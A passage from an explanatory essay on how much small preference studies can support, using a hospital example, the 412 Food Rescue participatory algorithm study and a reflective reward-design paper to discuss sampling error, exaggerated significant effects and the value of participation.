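where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The √2 is there because both studies have sampling error. An average weight from the hospital's 20 people has a standard error of about 0.24, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.35 (if the two weights vary independently). Dependants lead waiting time by only 0.1, so z is 0.29 and a second sample would reverse the order 42% of the time. Years of life gained lead dependants by 1.0, and a second sample would reverse that about 2% of the time.

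By the same formula, a result that only just reaches the usual significance threshold (z = 1.96) would change direction in 8% of repeats and miss the threshold in half of them. The formula accounts only for random variation in who is sampled. If the hospital had recruited its volunteers in the staff canteen, a plausible second sample would include people who never eat there, and no formula can predict their views.

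### Six claims in order of difficulty

Some conclusions need much more evidence than others. The table starts with the least demanding.

| Claim | What it demands | What about 20 people can support |
|---|---|---|
| The method can be carried out | Participants finish, and the models beat simple guesses on held-out answers | Yes, for similar people |
| People differ | Individual models that beat a pooled model, or repeated questions that rule out noise | That differences exist, and very roughly how large they are |
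| These participants prefer A | Answers from all of them, some of them repeated | A clear answer, unless the vote is close |
| Most of a population prefers A | A random sample | Only a lopsided majority |
| This is how much each feature matters | Precise weights and a stated range of options | Which features matter far more than others |
| Subgroups differ | Enough people in every subgroup | Almost nothing |

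Even if all 20 people finish the task, the share of similar people who could finish it remains uncertain. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, which is good enough to justify a larger study.

For the second claim, 20 people can show that weights vary, but give only a rough estimate of how much. If true weights follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 1 in the sample, the population's standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.46. Error in estimating each person's weights widens that range.

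A random sample of 20 people can show that most of a population prefers A only if at least 15 of them prefer it, because at 14 the Wilson interval still includes 50%. If 60% of the population prefers A, only 13% of such samples will have 15 or more people who prefer it.

The fifth claim is harder to support than it looks because people usually want a ratio. The hospital's averages suggest that years of life gained matter three times as much as dependants. But the weight on dependants could be close to zero, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to more than 70. The study supports ranking years of life gained above dependants, but it provides almost no information about how much more they matter.

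For the last claim, suppose the sample includes eight nurses and six surgeons. The difference between their average weights has a standard error of 0.59, so it has to exceed 1.16 to be significant. That is larger than the standard deviation of the weights across the whole staff, so the study could detect only a very large disagreement between nurses and surgeons.

A study doesn't have to establish every claim on the list. Researchers who want to demonstrate a method can stop at the first claim, and a committee that wants to understand its own preferences can stop at the third.

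### Two conclusions for the hospital

The draft conclusion fails on several counts. It puts dependants ahead of waiting time on a difference that a second sample would reverse four times in ten. It extends an answer about elderly dependants to all dependants, and it compares nurses with other staff on the strength of eight people. A defensible version would be longer and duller:

"Twenty staff members, drawn at random from 2,000, each compared 30 pairs of invented patients in one session. Models of individual staff correctly predicted 83% of the answers we had held back. On average, these staff gave more weight to years of life gained than to elderly dependants or time on the waiting list, and a second random sample would probably agree. We can't say which of the other two matters more to staff, or whether nurses and surgeons differ. We didn't repeat any questions, so we don't know how stable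 the answers are."

If the 20 people are the entire transplant committee, the standard error of the difference between two average weights falls from 0.35 to 0.14. A difference of 0.1 is still too small to show which weight is larger, but the hospital can now find out by asking the same people more questions.

### Why significant effects come out too large

Suppose the true average weight on weekly work hours is 0.3, and only 13 of the 20 staff finish the questionnaire, so the standard error is about 0.3. The estimate is significant only if it is further from zero than

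1.96 × 0.3 ≈ 0.59

The estimate is significant 17% of the time. Every significant estimate is at least nearly double the true weight, and on average they are two and a half times as large. If the hospital reports the weight only when it is significant, it will always overstate it.

| People | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate |
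|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 17% | 0.75 |
| 53 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 52% | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 85% | 0.33 |

The true weight is 0.3 in every row. The exaggeration nearly disappears with 120 people because most possible estimates, including those slightly below 0.3, exceed the threshold.

David Lane and William Dunlap described this bias in 1978, in an article about journals that prefer significant results. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call it a Type M error, for magnitude, in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), its best-known treatment. They recommend calculating the likely exaggeration from an effect size taken from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be inflated. They also warn of Type S errors, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In the first row of the table, about one significant result in a hundred has the wrong sign. For a true difference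 of 0.3 between ten nurses and ten surgeons, about one in nineteen would, and the average significant estimate would be four times too large.

In a small study, an estimate has to be large to be significant, whatever the true effect is. In 2017, Eric Loken and Gelman criticised the argument, sometimes used to defend small studies, that an effect must be strong if it was significant even in so few people.

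The bias comes from selecting results, so it doesn't affect an estimate that researchers would have published whatever its size. Readers should therefore check whether a paper reports everything it measured, and be more suspicious of one striking result picked from many.

### The food donation study

The study of 412 Food Rescue took a year. The charity's staff emailed their contact list, and Lee and colleagues replied to people in the order they responded, while trying to keep the group varied. They recruited eight recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. All three employees who oversee the matching of donations also took part. Everyone except one person was white, and 14 of the 16 people who answered a demographic questionnaire had at least a bachelor's degree.

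The study included all of the charity's dispatchers and a self-selected handful of its partners, but none of the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about the delivery service, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

The study collected much more detail from each participant than most preference studies do. Participants spent an hour answering 40 to 50 comparisons while thinking aloud, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. They also wrote their own scoring rules, setting how many points an organisation should get for each feature. In a later session of up to an hour and a half, they saw both models, without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better.

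Before that session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, which neither model had used. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted between 56% and 94% of answers, averaging 83%. The handwritten rules averaged 78%. Treating each person as one observation gives a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 13, so either kind of model might be better in general. Lee and colleagues rightly don't say which is. Noothigattu and colleagues gave a figure of roughly 90% for this project, but it fits only half of the 14 people. For the person whose fitted model predicted 56% of answers, the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 69%, so that model may have done no better than chance.

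Participants' comments about the models are more revealing than the accuracies. Ten of the 15 who finished chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. One food pantry director picked his own rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. An employee of the charity found that comparisons made her think about travel time, while writing rules made her favour poorer areas. Another participant had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter.

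These few people are enough to show that the way researchers ask questions can change the values they find, and that people do not always endorse the model that best predicts their choices. A survey of a thousand people who each answered 14 questions would not have shown either.

Lee and colleagues make two further claims that need more caution. The first is that taking part made people see the algorithm and the charity as fairer. Participants said so in interviews, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. But the study had no comparison group, the interviewers had built the system, and the eight people who dropped out early never gave a final opinion.

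The other claim is that participation improved the results. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer trips. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, the algorithm scored 42 and the dispatchers 68. But picking recipients at random scored even lower, at 32. The simulation shows that this algorithm would have spread donations better than the dispatchers did, but not that participation was the reason. Testing that would require comparing it with a sensible algorithm that the researchers designed alone.

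It also matters whose models made the collective choice. On average, participants wanted the charity's staff to have 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three employees' models therefore got about 15 votes out of 100, more than eight times as many as a donor's. With weights this uneven, the 23 models give about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. Eight of the 23, including four of the six donors' models, belonged to people who had left the study before the session in which participants chose between their two models.

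The counts of 18 and 19 participants given earlier come from papers that reused the data. The original study has 23 models from 24 people, because one couple shared a model. Counting the couple as one participant, 15 of the 23 completed every individual session. The later teams probably received or kept different subsets of the original 23. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* also includes an eighth feature that the papers counting 19 people leave out, the type of donation (common food such as bread, or less common food such as meat).

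A single number of participants would therefore be misleading. It is better to give 23 for the final algorithm, 15 for the later interviews and 19 for the comparison of aggregation rules. All of these papers describe the same few people in Pittsburgh, so a finding that appears in three of them still comes from one sample.

### Thirty people in dialogue with a chatbot

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system meant to learn a person's values through conversation. The system shows someone a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks whether each is acceptable, and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is basing these judgements on, suggests others, and asks for a response. The person then judges one more example, chosen because the system is unsure about it. The language model uses the whole conversation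 to predict the person's verdict on new cases.

The abstract reports studies with 30 participants and a 9–12% improvement in accuracy over a method without the reflective questions. The 9 and 12 are the separate results, in percentage points, of two studies on different subjects, not a margin of uncertainty from one study of 30 people.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
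| Subject | Whether an agent picking apples behaves respectfully | Moral Machine dilemmas |
| Accuracy without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 9 (5 to 13) | 12 (4 to 27) |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.05 |

(Study 1 uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on behaviour a person accepts and on behaviour they reject, so that guessing scores 50%.)

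The gain in Study 1 is fairly convincing. Blair and colleagues compared the two methods on the same people, which removes much of the variation between participants. The interval suggests a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of 4 points would have been significant. The estimated gain of 9 points is well above that, so it is unlikely to be much exaggerated.

Study 2 is much weaker. Its standard error is around 6 points, so only gains above roughly 12 would normally be significant, and its estimate is almost exactly 12. If the true gain were 9 points, as in Study 1, a study like this would reach significance about one time in three, and the significant estimates would average about 15 points. The lopsided interval also suggests that one or two people with very large gains raised the average. At least one of the nine participants can't have gained anything, because nine gains out of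 nine would have produced a p-value below 0.01. With so few people, the type of bootstrap that Blair and colleagues used also tends to give intervals about a fifth too narrow.

An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), is less cautious about this result and calls the gain in Study 2 "significantly" higher, a word that the 2025 version drops. The two versions also describe the comparison method differently. In the 2024 version, it uses only what participants wrote before the reflective questions. In the 2025 version, its examples also include ones chosen because the system was unsure. If the 2024 description is right, the full method may have had more examples to learn from as well as more reflection, although charts in both versions show equal numbers of examples for the two methods.

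The order of the tasks raises another doubt. Participants talked to the system before they labelled the test cases, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. A model built on what they wrote before the suggestions would then be predicting views they no longer held, so some of the gain could come from the system changing people's views rather than capturing their existing views more accurately. To separate the two effects, researchers could also have participants label some cases before the conversation, or give some participants a conversation without suggestions.

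Both studies also compared the method with small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person. In Study 1 these networks reached 59%, so the conversation did better with only four examples. In Study 2 the better type of network reached 79%, compared with 65% for the conversation. These results suggest that conversation can help when there are very few labels, but that about ten minutes of labelling may work better on a subject like the Moral Machine.

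Blair and colleagues also conclude that people in Study 1 held truly different ideas of respect. The conversations support this. The researchers counted 12 features in people's explanations, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Their other argument is less convincing. They infer deep disagreement from the fact that a single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, despite having 21 times as much data as a network trained on one person's labels. But everyone labelled the same 50 scenarios, so the extra data covered no new situations. The participants also agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, so a network that had learned the majority view should have done better than chance. The failure is probably due more to the network than to disagreement about respect.

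All 30 participants came from the University of Waterloo and were aged 18 to 39. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the group was fairly homogeneous and the results may not hold for other people or other values. A fair summary is that, for 21 people at one university, the full method predicted judgements of respectful behaviour about 5 to 13 points better than the version without reflection, and that results for nine others were in the same direction.

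### The case for small studies

Some critics treat every small study as a failed large one. This is unfair to at least three kinds of study.

The first kind of small study includes everyone it draws conclusions about. One example is a study of the whole transplant committee, which adding outsiders would make worse. The food donation study could also qualify if its conclusions are limited to the three employees who match donations. They were an important group to ask about a tool that guides their work.

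This defence works only if everybody answers. If 17 of the 20 committee members respond and split 10 to 7, the three who are missing could turn the result into a tie. A complete count also doesn't remove inconsistency. Suppose the true split is 12 to 8, each member answers once, and each departs from their usual answer 15% of the time. The recorded vote would then show the wrong majority 11% of the time and a tie 16% of the time. The result also becomes outdated as members leave. If a fifth are replaced every year, only about half of the original committee will remain after three years. Even a complete count of the committee doesn't measure patients' views.

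The second kind of study needs detail about each person more than it needs many people. The curved model that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested beat the linear one on both measures only in the kidney data, which had just 77 participants but by far the most answers from each. The comparison is loose because the datasets cover different subjects, but answering many questions about how a person decides takes hundreds of responses from that person or a long conversation with them. Twenty interviews have an 88% chance of including at least one person with a view that 10% of the population holds, so they are good for finding out what to ask in a later survey.

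Studying a few people in depth can't show how common a view is, though, and taking part can change the participants' views. After several hours of comparing models and explaining their choices, the food donation participants were no longer typical donors and volunteers. One doubted at first that an algorithm could help at all, but came to trust it "wholeheartedly". The participants' considered views may be a better guide to policy than a stranger's first reaction, but they are a worse guide to what other donors currently think.

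The third defence is that taking part is valuable in itself. A hospital that asks its staff how to rank patients shows them respect, learns things that managers don't know, and gives them a rule they can understand and challenge. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, make this case for AI in general. They argue that participation can make decisions more accountable and bring in the knowledge of the people affected, and that at its best it gives communities new skills and more control. None of these benefits depends on how precise the study's estimates are.

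But Birhane and colleagues also give the strongest reasons to be wary of this defence. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for show or uses their involvement to justify decisions it has already made. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Their examples include British colonial administrations that ruled through local chiefs and presented this as participation.

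The value of taking part therefore depends on what happens afterwards. If the hospital's 20 staff can change the scoring rule, or reject it, the exercise may be worthwhile even if their average weights are imprecise. If managers only want to announce that the rule "reflects staff values", they are making a claim about all 2,000 staff, and the sample of 20 has to support it statistically. The 20 may well have gained from taking part, but the other 1,980 staff and the patients did not.
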